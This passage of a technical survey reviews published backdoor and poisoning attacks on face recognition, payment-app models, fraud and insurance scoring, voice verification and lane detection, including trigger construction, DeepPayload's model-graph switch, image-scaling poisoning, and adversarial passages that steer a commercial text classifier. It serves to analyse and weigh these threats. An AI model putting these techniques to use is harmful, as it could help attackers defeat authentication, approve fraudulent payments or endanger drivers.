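The attacker must know who the accomplices will be and have their photographs, whereas a FIBA patch works for people the insider has never met. One embedding also cannot be close to many different faces. Wu and colleagues tested printed patches on two commercial systems with 20 volunteers, and counted an attack as successful only if every accomplice got in.

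| Number of accomplices | Face++ | ArcSoft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 86% |
| 2 | 41% | 47% |
| 3 or more | 2% or less | 2% or less |

If two accomplices' chances were independent, both would get past Face++ about 0.87 × 0.87 = 76% of the time. The measured rate of 41% shows how much matching one face to the shared embedding interferes with matching the other. It therefore helps to choose accomplices who resemble both the insider and each other. In a first simulation with randomly picked accomplices, the attack succeeded 90% of the time for one accomplice, 22% for two and 3% for three. With selected accomplices and full knowledge of the model, success averaged 99%, 87% and 69% across six models.

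UniID can thus let in one or two particular people, while FIBA can let in any number. Lighting also limits UniID, which worked more than 80% of the time at ordinary indoor light levels but only about 10% of the time at twice the usual brightness. The tests used visible-light cameras, but some access systems use infrared.

Wu and colleagues also found that raising the threshold far enough to stop most of the attacks made a research model reject nearly 40% of genuine users, which no commercial operator would accept. Existing methods of detecting patches, designed for general image classifiers, still let a single accomplice through 79% of the time.

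### A lamp instead of an insider

Both attacks depend on an insider's cooperation. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the enrolled person is an unwitting victim. The attacker installs an LED lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to notice in the room where people register. Many cameras read a picture line by line, so the flicker leaves coloured stripes across the victim's photograph. The attacker later logs in as the victim under a similar lamp.

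In simulations on pictures of different people, with up to three attempts each, the coloured stripes succeeded 88% of the time against a service from Baidu and 85% against another called Clarify. The attack was much less successful with a real lamp. Li and colleagues used two models of phone to photograph five participants, who formed ten pairs. Depending on the phone and the face recognition system, the attack succeeded for 10% to 40% of the pairs, again with up to three attempts. The lamp was half a metre from the phone. In one set-up, moving it to 1 metre reduced success to 20%, and at 1.5 metres the attack failed.

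The simulated 88% is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve in an office. The researchers suspect that sensor noise, different lighting and misaligned stripes explain the gap. An attacker would also have to control the light at both enrolment and login. Even so, the attack deserves an operator's attention, because a guard watching the victim register would see an ordinary person under an ordinary-looking lamp and would not know to intervene.

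### Templates that update themselves

Some systems keep updating a user's stored embedding, or template, after enrolment to account for changes such as ageing or a new beard. Each time the system recognises the user with enough confidence, it adds the new picture to the template. In *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic describe how an attacker could exploit this by presenting a series of disguises, each a little closer to the attacker's own face.

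In an invented example, the system accepts a face if its embedding is within 45 degrees of the template (a cosine similarity of about 0.71). After accepting a face, it moves the template halfway towards the new embedding. The victim's template is at 0 degrees and the attacker's face is at 80, so the system would reject the attacker.

1. The attacker presents a disguise at 40 degrees. The system accepts it and moves the template to 20.
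2. The attacker presents a disguise at 60 degrees, which is 40 away from the template. The system accepts it and moves the template to 40.
3. The attacker's bare face at 80 degrees is now 40 away, and the system accepts it.

The victim's face, at 0 degrees, is also 40 degrees from the new template, so the victim can still log in and has no reason to complain. The attacker needs repeated, unobserved access to the camera and a first disguise that passes as the victim, but does not need an insider or access to the database. Lovisotto and colleagues report that the attack worked in more than 70% of cases with fewer than ten poisoned samples if the attacker knew the network, and in about 15% if not. They tested research models, not commercial products.

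Lovisotto and colleagues propose detecting the attack by monitoring how the template changes. Day-to-day variation in a user's appearance shifts the template in many directions, while the poisoned samples all shift it towards one other person. A system that never updates its templates is immune to the attack, but its users have to enrol again as they age.

### Whether these attacks are backdoors

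FIBA is arguably a backdoor because the system as a whole admits anyone wearing a trigger the attacker chose and works normally for everyone else. The system rejects a stranger wearing the patch before the insider enrols, but accepts the same stranger afterwards. The insider's enrolment has therefore planted something in the system, and whether it is in the weights or the database would probably matter little to an operator who discovered it.

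The case against calling this attack a backdoor is that the model doesn't change. The extractor gives a patched face the same embedding before and after the insider enrols, and only the list of stored embeddings has changed. An engineer who copied the model to a clean device would not copy a backdoor, which is also true when the attack uses malicious program code. The model already tended to confuse patched faces, and adversarial examples exploit this kind of existing weakness. *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) uses the term "adversarial example" for a very similar attack, in which the attacker registers a picture with faint added noise that matches many people.

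The FIBA paper seems to accept part of this objection. It calls its method a backdoor attack but says that traditional backdoor defences do not apply, because the method exploits natural flaws in face recognition. Neural Cleanse, for example, has no planted label to find, because FIBA does not tamper with the model's training.

FIBA is best described as a backdoor in the system, not in the model, so it needs a different defence. Replacing a tampered extractor with a clean copy removes a backdoor trained into it, but would leave FIBA working. Deleting the insider's record removes the FIBA backdoor, although another insider could plant a new one the next day.

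The label fits the other attacks less well:

- Wu and colleagues call the UniID patch "a special backdoor trigger", but the accomplices do not wear it when they log in. The only thing that could count as a trigger is an accomplice's own face, as in the master key attack by Guo and colleagues. An altered enrolment record is a plainer description.
- Template poisoning likewise ends with a record that matches two people. The attacker needs no trigger afterwards, so despite the title *Biometric Backdoors*, this is poisoning of the database.
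- The LED attack can be either. Li and colleagues also tested systems that retrain their model on the registered photographs. There the striped pictures become training data, and the result can be a true backdoor in the model. If the system only stores an embedding, the attack belongs with FIBA.

In the retrained systems, the coloured stripes succeeded in 89% and 86% of simulated attacks on two face datasets. Repairing one of these models with Neural Cleanse lowered the rate only from 89% to 79%, and the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovered did not resemble the stripes. The stripes also succeeded 82% of the time against a research model that nobody had retrained. The models and datasets differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the effect comes from a weakness the models had before retraining. That would also help explain why Neural Cleanse, which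 targets planted behaviour, lowered the success rate so little.

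## Payment: apps, fraud detectors and voice checks

A payment can depend on other models besides a face check. Services combine them differently, so the table gives only a rough idea of what an attacker would gain from a backdoor in each model and what could still stop the attack.

| Model | What the attacker gains | Checks that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Face or voice verification | Access to someone else's account | Liveness check, PIN, registered phone, fraud scoring |
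| Card or cash recognition | A wrong card number, currency or amount | The bank's approval of the card, the user's own eyes |
| Fraud scoring | A suspicious payment goes through without review | Login, transfer limits, a complaint from the victim |

A thief with a stolen phone could use a backdoor in the face check to open the payment app, but a large transfer to a new recipient might still get a high fraud score. A backdoor in the fraud model would not get the thief past the login, so it would be more useful to criminals who already control an account or have talked customers into sending the money themselves. A backdoor in cash recognition mostly endangers people who cannot check a banknote by sight, and does not directly let anyone steal money.

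### A switch inside a finished model

The model in a phone app has frozen weights and a file format designed for running it rather than training it, so an attacker cannot simply retrain it on poisoned data. *DeepPayload* describes an attack that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new parts to the model. These parts include the second, trigger-detecting network that Gu and colleagues only imagined.

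1. The attacker unpacks the app and converts the model file into a graph of mathematical operations. The input is the point that no other operation feeds into, and the output is the point that feeds into no other.
2. The attacker adds a branch that starts at the input. It shrinks or enlarges the picture to 160 × 160 pixels and passes it to a small network, the trigger detector, which estimates the probability g(x) that the picture x contains the trigger.
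3. At the end of the branch, the attacker adds a switch that selects either the original model's output f(x) or a fixed output y_t.
4. The attacker gives the new output the old one's name, so that the app can find it, and puts the altered file back in the app.

Neural networks have no "if" command, so the researchers built the switch from ordinary arithmetic:

c = sign(max(0, g(x) − 0.5))

output = c · y_t + (1 − c) · f(x)

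The sign function gives 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. If the detector outputs a probability of 0.9 that the trigger is present, the maximum is 0.4, so c is 1 and the app receives y_t. At a probability of 0.2, the maximum is 0, so c is 0 and the app receives the original output. Training could not easily produce such an abrupt switch, because it needs functions that change gradually, but nobody has to train the altered model.

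The original model therefore loses accuracy only when the detector mistakenly detects a trigger. On five standard image networks, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, and the extra branch added less than 2 milliseconds per image.

The switch works like a line of program code, but it is part of the model file, so this is a true backdoor. It is easier to see than a backdoor in the weights, because an engineer who opened the graph would find a branch running from the input straight to the output, which ordinary image models don't have.

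### What the 93.5% measures

To train the detector, the researchers pasted photographs of the trigger into copies of 13,394 ordinary pictures, varying the trigger's size, angle and brightness. They needed only five photographs of each trigger. They also pasted other objects into copies so that the detector would not react to every pasted object.

The researchers then asked 30 people to make the trigger objects and photograph them indoors, outdoors and in portraits. Each person also took one photograph without a trigger in each setting. The three triggers were a red alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T and a face mask.

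| Trigger | Photographs with the trigger that the detector caught | Share of alarms that were correct | Accuracy on all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a screen | 89.3% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter | 58.1% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| Face mask | 73.2% | 85.7% | 81.0% |

The abstract of *DeepPayload* gives 93.5% as the rate at which the backdoor "can be triggered". That figure is the detector's accuracy for the best of the three triggers, which also counts correct results on photographs without a trigger. The attack success rate, as other studies measure it, is 89.3% for the icon and 58.1% for the handwritten letter. The letter was detected only 44.8% of the time indoors.

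The face mask has a different weakness in that it causes more false alarms. Each person took as many photographs without a trigger as with a mask, so the figures imply false alarms on about 12% of the ordinary photographs, compared with about 2% for the icon. The researchers used the icon as the trigger when they measured the small loss of accuracy in the five networks. A mask would probably reduce the original model's accuracy more and make the backdoor easier to notice.

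The researchers argue that an attacker can tolerate missed triggers by adjusting the object's size, angle and lighting until the trigger works. This is reasonable for someone alone with a phone, but repeated attempts would be riskier at a shop's payment terminal with a cashier watching.

This physical test used a good variety of cameras and places, but it covered only the detector. The photographs did not go through a payment app's camera software or a liveness check.

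### The study of Android apps

To find out how many real apps were vulnerable to the attack, the researchers crawled 43,507 apps from Google Play and found 116 that contained a model in TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite format. An automatic program added the backdoor to each model and rebuilt the app. Of the altered apps, 54 still ran, which is 47% of the 116 but only about 0.1% of all the apps crawled.

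Seven of the 54 come from the store's finance category, including a bank app, a credit card service and a payment app with more than 100 million downloads. The study is often cited on payment backdoors because of the payment app. But the researchers counted an attack as successful if the altered app did not crash, and they do not report showing the payment app a trigger. They list it only as "payment app" and do not say what its model did. The model might have checked faces or read card numbers, or done something unrelated to authorising payments. The study therefore shows that someone could replace the model in this app, but it does not show that a trigger could approve a payment.

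The researchers demonstrated a working trigger in a traffic sign recogniser, a simple face authentication app and a banknote recogniser. The face app mistook a person holding up a sheet with a handwritten sign for somebody else. The researchers tested their own copies of the apps, and the study shows a pair of screenshots for each app rather than a success rate. The only banknote recogniser among the 54 apps had somewhat more than 100 downloads.

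Of the 62 apps in which the attack failed, 34 resisted because they had some protection against repackaging. For example, an app can check at start-up whether it still carries the developer's signature, and shut down if it doesn't. The other 28 failures came from limits of the attack program:

- It could not decode the models of 18 apps.
- Eight apps had models for inputs such as speech or text, which the detector could not handle.
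- Two apps used a number format that did not fit the detector.

The researchers expect that an attacker could overcome these 28 failures with more programming. Even the 34 protected apps may not be safe, because an attacker might be able to change the model without rebuilding the app. If the app downloads its model while running, someone who controls the network connection could replace the model during the download. If the app keeps the model in shared storage, a malicious app could overwrite it. The study did not test either method.

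The method that the paper did test requires the victim to install the altered app. An attacker who can get a victim to do that could also change the app's code, for instance to steal passwords, and would not need a backdoor in a model. But malware scanners look mainly at code, so they are more likely to miss a change to the model. When the researchers submitted the altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, none of those programs flagged them. The researchers reported the problem to the apps' developers.

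In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) later tried to make the attack harder to spot than *DeepPayload*, which they say visibly changes a model's structure. They collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models. Their method converts an app's model into a trainable form, retrains it on poisoned pictures and returns it to the original format without changing its structure. On the real app models they attacked, its average success rate was 12.5% higher than *DeepPayload*'s.

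The trigger is less practical, though. A separate network hides secret text in each picture by slightly changing its pixels, and the changes differ from picture to picture. This suits an attacker who can upload an edited file. Wei and colleagues also describe a security camera system that fails to detect a rifle when the trigger appears in the scene, but it is hard to see how a person could show the camera an invisible pattern that has to match each frame. *DeepPayload* is less stealthy, but its triggers can be held in the hand.

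Neither study attacked a live payment service. Research from 2025 and 2026 does not appear to include any test of a backdoor in a commercial payment model or face-payment terminal. The closest evidence comes from the tests on commercial face services and door devices, which involved no payments and did not change the manufacturers' models.

### Fraud scoring

A fraud model usually takes a row of a table as input instead of a picture. The row might hold the amount, the time, the recipient's country and the age of the account. The trigger is a value, or a combination of values, that the model has learned to associate with honest customers. To use it, the attacker has to make a real transaction with those values. Some of them, such as the age of the account, can't be chosen as freely as a sticker can be put on a face.

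Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, tested these attacks on detectors of vehicle insurance fraud, which is similar in form to payment fraud. They trained a small neural network and a set of decision trees on 12,335 real claims. They invented three suspicious claims, marked them as honest and added each to the training data in increasing numbers. To see whether the model had learned a general pattern, they tested 20 variations that shared only the trigger values with the original claim.

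The attack usually took at least 200 identical copies, or 1.6% of the training data, to make a model accept even the copied claim. The most effective trigger included the car make "Mecedes", a misspelling that occurs only three times in the training data. With this trigger, the neural network accepted the copied claim after 40 copies, but it took more than 200 for the network to reliably accept the variations. One of the other two triggers never worked on the variations.

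Two hundred identical claims would look strange, and routine deduplication would remove them. Kühlem and colleagues therefore repeated the test with claims that shared only the trigger values. This barely affected the decision trees. The neural network learned one of the three patterns, but not reliably, even with 1,000 added claims. They conclude that the attack is not a promising option for a criminal.

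The same method worked much better on a model that predicts the cost of a customer's health insurance claims. A single added record, among 11,123, halved the prediction for that record, and a few more lowered it for other customers who shared the pattern. A dishonest broker could use such a backdoor to offer cheap policies. Kühlem and colleagues suspect that the health data made the attack easier because some influential columns contain rare values. The health network also had 52,291 adjustable weights, compared with 701 in the fraud network. The decision trees for fraud also became far easier to attack when the researchers made them much more complex.

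The fraud detector may also have resisted the attack because it flagged claims so readily. The decision trees caught 88 of the 92 fraudulent test claims but also flagged 639 of the 1,450 honest ones. A bank that flagged 44% of honest payments would soon lose customers, so a real payment model has to flag fewer of them, and an attacker might need fewer poisoned records to make it classify a fraudulent payment as honest.

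Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, achieved much higher success rates. One of their datasets has 589,000 loan records, and they describe an applicant who wants a model to predict that the loan will be repaid. In the simplest attack, they set a single column to a value 10% beyond its normal range. This almost always worked, but anyone checking for out-of-range values would find it. For a less obvious trigger, they set the three most influential columns to their most common values, a combination that no clean record contained.

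With up to 3% of the training data poisoned, the less obvious trigger succeeded nearly 100% of the time in most tests. It also worked on XGBoost, a decision-tree method. Financial firms often prefer such methods because they can explain the decisions to regulators. On the loan data, the trigger's success rate against the neural network DeepFM ranged from 81% to 99% over five runs. Accuracy on clean records hardly changed, though the loan models were only 66% to 67% accurate without a backdoor.

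The attacker's greater freedom probably explains much of the contrast with the insurance study. Pleiter and colleagues chose whichever columns worked best and wrote the trigger values directly into the test records. Kühlem and colleagues tried to keep their claims realistic, and designed one trigger around details that a claimant could influence. The near-perfect rates show that a model can learn the trigger, but not whether a loan applicant could produce the three values it requires. Pleiter and colleagues mainly consider an outside company that trains the model or an attacker who controls part of the data. For a lender with 500,000 records, poisoning 3% means altering 15,000 of them.

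The work closest to bank payments is *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues, 2023), which uses customers' transaction histories. It treats each history as a sequence of merchant category codes, which record the type of shop. The trigger is one or two rare codes at the end of the sequence. A customer could produce it by buying something from an unusual kind of shop, which makes it more practical than most triggers for tabular data.

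The researchers poisoned 10% of the training histories and flipped their labels. In one version, they froze everything in the model except the numbers that represent the two rare codes. Customers who never use those codes get exactly the same result as before, so a bank comparing the two models on ordinary histories sees no difference.

The models predicted whether a customer would leave the bank, which of two age groups the customer belonged to, and whether the customer was married. None of them detected fraud. The backdoor was fairly reliable only for marital status, where 82% to 86% of histories with the trigger got the attacker's label, depending on the type of network. The range was 48% to 76% for age and 41% to 67% for leaving the bank. The 41% result is almost no effect, because the clean version of that model was right 62% of the time and so already gave the opposite label in 38%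 of cases. Ermilova and colleagues have therefore shown that a model trained on transaction data can hide a backdoor, but their success rates are weak evidence about fraud detectors.

### Getting false records into a bank's data

An outsider would find it hard to poison a bank's fraud model on the scale of these experiments. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that the training data is generally not available online, and that banks process so many transactions that even a large, coordinated group of fraudsters could hardly add enough to affect training. The paper considers evasion a more pressing risk, where criminals design each fraud to get past a model that hasn't been tampered with.

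The argument is convincing for an attack that needs 1% or more of the data, but less so for a trigger made of very rare values, because the data contains few legitimate examples with those values to offset the false ones, as the misspelt car make showed. Criminals can also influence some labels. If they move money between accounts they control, no victim complains, and the bank may record suspicious-looking transfers as legitimate. Insiders and outside data suppliers can poison the data more easily, since they can change the records themselves.

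A bank also cannot rely on routine data cleaning. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tabular data, tested two popular methods for finding unusual records on datasets in which 2% of the rows were poisoned. In one dataset with 520 poisoned rows, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. DBSCAN found 94 of the poisoned rows but also flagged more than half of the clean ones.

Some figures quoted for attacks on fraud models don't measure backdoors. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, cites an experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels at random reduced the share of insurance fraud that a model caught from 88% to 47%. This is availability poisoning, because the damage affects all claims and requires no trigger.

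*Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of a "backdoored fraud detector" that also needs to be interpreted with care. The paper studies Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that reads a description of a situation and selects one of several permitted answers. It illustrates the danger with a series of large transfers from a new account. The model would normally send the transfers for review, but it changes its answer when the letters "cf" appear at the start of the text.

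This example is only an illustration. The experiment used NanoJev, a small separate model that the researchers could train themselves, to send customer-support requests to the right team. The attack was meant to make the model send requests containing the trigger to the billing team. With poisoned examples equal to 5% of the clean training data, it succeeded 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the trigger and training method. At 10%, the success rate was 93% to 100%. "james bond" worked better as a trigger than "cf".

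The researchers could not plant a backdoor in the commercial model Jev because they had no access to its training, but they could still control its answers by adding a specially written passage to the request. With either of their two best methods, Jev gave the attacker's answer at least 97% of the time in each of three customer-support tasks. These passages are adversarial examples, because Jev had not learned any trigger. If a bank let such a model approve payments based on text that customers can write, these passages would be a more immediate problem than a backdoor.

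### Voice checks

Some companies verify callers by voice, comparing embeddings of speech much as face recognition systems compare embeddings of faces. An attacker has the same problem as with face recognition, because the training data probably has no label for the customer.

*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020) avoids this problem by grouping training speakers with similar voices. The attacker adds a different trigger sound to some recordings in each group, and the model learns to place each sound near the voices of its group. An unknown customer will probably resemble one of the groups, so the attacker can play the sounds in turn until one is accepted. Because this takes several attempts, a bank could limit the attack by locking the account after a few failures.

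*MASTERKEY* (2023) instead uses a single trigger for every customer. In its scenario, the attacker publishes poisoned recordings or a poisoned model, which a company then uses. The attacker phones the company and plays the trigger, which sounds like normal speech. The researchers built 53 poisoned models from six designs and tested each against 310 people who were not in the training data. They also played the trigger through a cable, through the air and over the telephone network. When designing the trigger, they simulated how loudspeakers, rooms and phone lines distort sound. The over-the-air and telephone tests provide physical evidence, but the target was a research model, not a bank's telephone service.

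High success rates are common in this field. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports up to 98.9% for EmoBack, which uses an emotional tone of voice as its trigger. EmoBack required poisoning 5% to 10% of the training data, and its success varied with the emotion and the type of model. Another attack used software that converts one person's voice into another's, and reached 99.94% with only 1% of the data poisoned. These rates measure the model's response to the trigger, and a caller may still have to give a password or answer security questions.

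*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes how to target a particular customer with a poisoned model. The attacker ties different triggers to different training speakers, then uses the triggers of the speakers whose embeddings are closest to the customer's. Finding those speakers requires the customer's embedding or a recording from which to compute it. With a recording, the attacker could also try to clone the customer's voice, which requires no access to the bank's training data.

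## Driving: traffic signs, lanes and driving models

A model's output goes through several more steps in a car's software before the car acts on it, much as several checks can still stop a payment after a model has approved it. The backdoored network in *BadNets* labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but a car would drive through the junction without stopping only if every later step accepted that label.

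### From a wrong output to a moving car

*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* distinguishes two designs. A modular system divides the work into stages:

1. Perception models find lanes, signs, vehicles and people in the data from the cameras and other sensors.
2. Prediction models estimate where other road users will go next.
3. Planning software chooses a path and a speed.
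4. Control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

An end-to-end system leaves most of this to one or more models that make the driving decision directly from the sensor data, so other software has fewer intermediate results to check.

In a modular system, a perception error can be filtered out before it affects the car's movement. Tracking software compares each camera frame with earlier ones and may ignore something that appears only briefly. Suppose it accepts a new lane position only after five frames in a row agree. If a trigger works on 90% of frames and the failures are independent, it works on all five 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. At 60% per frame, the figure is 8%. But failures in neighbouring frames are rarely independent. A trigger that stays in view can cause the same error in every frame, and the tracking software then accepts the false lane position.

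A second sensor may also contradict the first, the control software may refuse an extreme command, and the driver may step in. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often some of these safeguards prevent an accident. The study ran OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that works with more than 300 car models, in a driving simulator. OpenPilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times.

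The experiments altered the perception model's output without a backdoor, by amounts that earlier studies had measured for adversarial patches. The later stages receive only this output, so the results also apply to a backdoor that produces similar errors. In one set of runs, the car ahead seemed 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was. In a second set, the predicted curvature of the lane was off by 3%, and a third set combined both errors. Each set had 120 runs in six traffic situations.

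Without safeguards, every run with an injected error ended in an accident. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any injected error. The table shows the share of accidents that each safeguard prevented.

| Safeguard | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Emergency brake that uses the same false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
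| Emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and emergency brake with its own sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |

A second sensor prevented every collision with the car ahead, but only when the emergency brake did not depend on the false data. It was much less useful against lane errors, because an emergency brake reacts to obstacles ahead, not to sideways drift. Some of those accidents were prevented only because the brake happened to stop the car before it left the lane.

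With both errors present, the driver alone prevented more accidents than the driver and the emergency brake together. The brake had priority over the driver, so it could block a necessary steering correction.

The simulated driver reacted 2.5 seconds after a warning or a visible danger. With a reaction time of 1 second, the driver prevented 77.5% of the accidents caused by wrong curvature, but only 40% with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds. The simulated driver always reacts eventually, which a real driver might not. Chen and colleagues did not test any of this in a real car or measure the effect of tracking over frames.

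### Traffic cones that redirect a lane

Lane errors were the hardest to catch in these simulations, and researchers have tested backdoors more thoroughly in lane detection than in any other part of driving. A lane detector marks each lane boundary in a camera frame as a series of points, and the car steers between the boundaries. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe their work in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* as the first physical backdoor attack on such a system.

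The assumed attacker supplies or labels training pictures for a car developer. The attacker can alter a small share of the pictures but does not control training or know which kind of lane detector the developer will use.

The trigger is a pair of traffic cones close together in the next lane, near the boundary, with one upright and the other on its side. Cones look ordinary on a road, but the researchers did not find this arrangement in the common traffic datasets they inspected. Both the shape and the position have to match, so that everyday roadworks do not activate the backdoor.

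In the version with changed labels, the attacker adds the cones to a picture and redraws the labelled lane boundary so that it leads into the neighbouring lane. A person checking the picture could notice that the labelled boundary doesn't follow the painted line.

The version with unchanged labels is harder to notice because it exploits the way developers shrink pictures before training. Shrinking a picture from 1,280 × 720 to 320 × 180 pixels turns each block of 16 pixels into one. If the program gives most of the weight to a few of the 16, an attacker can change only those few. The full-size picture then looks normal, but the small one shows a different scene.

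Let s₀ be a normal picture of a right turn, and s₁ a small picture of a left turn with the cones. The attacker looks for a picture s* that solves

min over s* of: ‖s* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s*) − s₁‖

where scale is the shrinking function. The first term keeps s* close to the normal picture, and the second makes its shrunken version close to the left turn with cones. A person who checks s* finds a right turn, no cones and a correct right-turn label. The lane detector trains on a left turn with cones and the same right-turn label, so it learns to report a right turn when the cones are present.

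The attacker has to know the shrinking function, but 20 of 21 open-source lane detectors used one of two common types. The attacker can prepare poisoned pictures for each likely function, and those made for the wrong function don't weaken the attack. A developer who inspected the shrunken pictures would find the mismatch, though Han and colleagues argue that labelling companies usually check only the originals.

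The researchers trained four kinds of lane detector on TuSimple, a public dataset with 3,626 labelled training pictures. For the version with changed labels, they poisoned 20 to 100 of these pictures (0.6% to 2.8%). They tested each detector on 50 clean pictures and on the same 50 with the cones added.

A lane detector does not choose from a list of labels, so they measured the attack by an angle:

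α = arccos( (P_sP_g · P_sP_t) / (|P_sP_g| · |P_sP_t|) )

P_s is the car's position in the frame, P_g is the point midway between the far ends of the true lane boundaries, and P_t is the corresponding point for the predicted boundaries. If P_g is 10 units straight ahead of the car and P_t is 4 units to the side of P_g, the angle at P_s is 21.8 degrees.

| Lane detector | No backdoor, cones present | Changed labels, 20 pictures | Changed labels, 100 pictures | Unchanged labels, left turn read as right | Unchanged labels, right turn read as left |
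|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 26.8° | 34.9° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 21.3° | 22.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 30.3° | 23.3° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 21.5° | 21.3° |

Twenty poisoned pictures were nearly as effective as a hundred. The detectors trained with changed labels kept their error below 3 degrees on clean pictures. The attack had a clear effect on the angles, but these are measured in the camera frame, so 25 degrees does not mean that a car would turn by 25 degrees.

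The paper's introduction gives a success rate of about 96%, but the conventional attack success rate that Han and colleagues calculate in the appendix is very low for every model. They explain that the attack bends only the car's own lane, while this calculation counts every lane in the picture. That is a fair reason to prefer the angle as a measure, but it leaves the 96% without clear support.

### What the test vehicles did

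Han and colleagues then placed real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road, using a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle made by Weston Robot. The backdoored detector mistook a right turn for a left turn, and the small vehicle turned left and hit roadside trees. For the Apollo car, the paper shows misdetected lanes and refers to videos, but does not describe the car's path.

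This crash is stronger evidence than the photograph of a stop sign in *BadNets*, because a physical trigger changed the movement of a vehicle. However, the paper reporting it doesn't give the vehicle's speed or the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a success rate. It also doesn't mention an emergency brake or a driver who tried to intervene. The crash shows that the error can pass through control software to the wheels when nothing else stops it, but not how often this would happen in a car with the usual safeguards.

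The effect of the attack also depends on how long the backdoor stays active, which it does only while the vehicle is at a certain distance from the cones. If that stretch of road were 10 metres long, a car at 50 km/h would cross it in 0.7 seconds. Tracking might smooth out such a short error, or the car might recover before it left the lane. But if the car did swerve, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react could not correct it in that time.

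### Mud as a trigger

A moving car records the cones from changing angles and distances, and in changing light. In *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier attacks ignored these changes. Their attack, BadLANE, uses a trigger without a fixed shape, modelled on mud or dirt on the road or the camera lens.

The shades of brown came from pictures of mud. For each poisoned picture, a program scattered 900 brown pixels within a 100 × 100 pixel square and placed the square at random. Because the pattern's shape and position vary, the lane detector learns to respond whenever there are enough brown pixels.

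To prepare the trigger for different weather and light, the researchers used meta-learning, which trains a model on many small related tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Here, each task pairs a road picture x with a mud pattern t_e under a simulated condition such as rain or shadow. A generator has to produce a trigger t_m that makes this loss small:

‖F(x + t_m) − F(x + t_e)‖² − λ · ‖F(x + t_m) − F(x)‖²

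F is the part of a clean lane detector that extracts features from a picture, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is small if the generated trigger affects the features as mud in the rain does. The second term rewards a trigger that clearly differs from an ordinary road. A copy of the generator trains for four steps on each task, and the shared generator then moves towards the average of the copies. After many tasks, its triggers combine traces of several conditions. Most of the poisoned pictures contain these triggers, and a few contain plain mud patterns.

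This method needs the feature extractor of the type of lane detector the attacker targets. Han and colleagues' attacker does not need to know the type, so BadLANE is more robust partly because it assumes that the attacker knows more.

BadLANE has four attack goals: making the lanes disappear, straightening a curved lane, rotating the lanes about their starting points, and shifting them sideways. In the main tests, the rotation was 4.5 degrees and the shift was 60 pixels. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the TuSimple training images and tested four lane detectors under eight kinds of change, including viewpoint, trigger size, sunlight and snow. Attack success is the share of lane points that fall within 20 pixels of the attacker's false positions. The table averages the paper's results over the four detectors.

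| Attack goal | Han and colleagues' cones | BadLANE | BadLANE's gain over the mean of three earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes disappear | 40.5% | 94.6% | 61.2 points |
| Lanes become straight | 92.2% | 92.4% | 0.5 points |
| Lanes rotate | 76.5% | 86.5% | 14.5 points |
| Lanes shift sideways | 70.3% | 90.7% | 24.5 points |

The paper's headline claim is an average gain of 25.15 points, which is the mean of the four gains in the last column. More than half of it therefore comes from the disappearance attack. The comparison covers the cones and two attacks designed for general image classifiers. The average gain over the cones alone is about 21 points.

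Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. The straightening attack shows almost no gain because many points on a straightened lane lie close to the real lane, which gives every method a high score. In the sideways test, no method scored below 50% on any detector. A small white square, the trigger from *BadNets*, scored 53% on PolyLaneNet under every condition, which suggests it had no effect. So a score near 50% in this test probably means that the attack failed, not that it half succeeded.

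When nothing in the scene changed, the cones scored 94.2% on LaneATT, close to BadLANE's 94.4%, but moving them lowered their score to 55.3%. This is partly because Han and colleagues tied the trigger to one position to avoid accidental activation. BadLANE's mud trigger isn't tied to one position, but mud is common, so a developer who tests a car on a dirty road could set off the backdoor by accident.

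When Zhang and colleagues removed the meta-learning, the average score under changed weather and light fell by 5 to 10 points, depending on the detector. Under changes of viewpoint and position, the score hardly fell, and for two detectors it rose slightly, so the shapeless trigger alone accounts for the robustness to a moving camera.

### A robot on a model road

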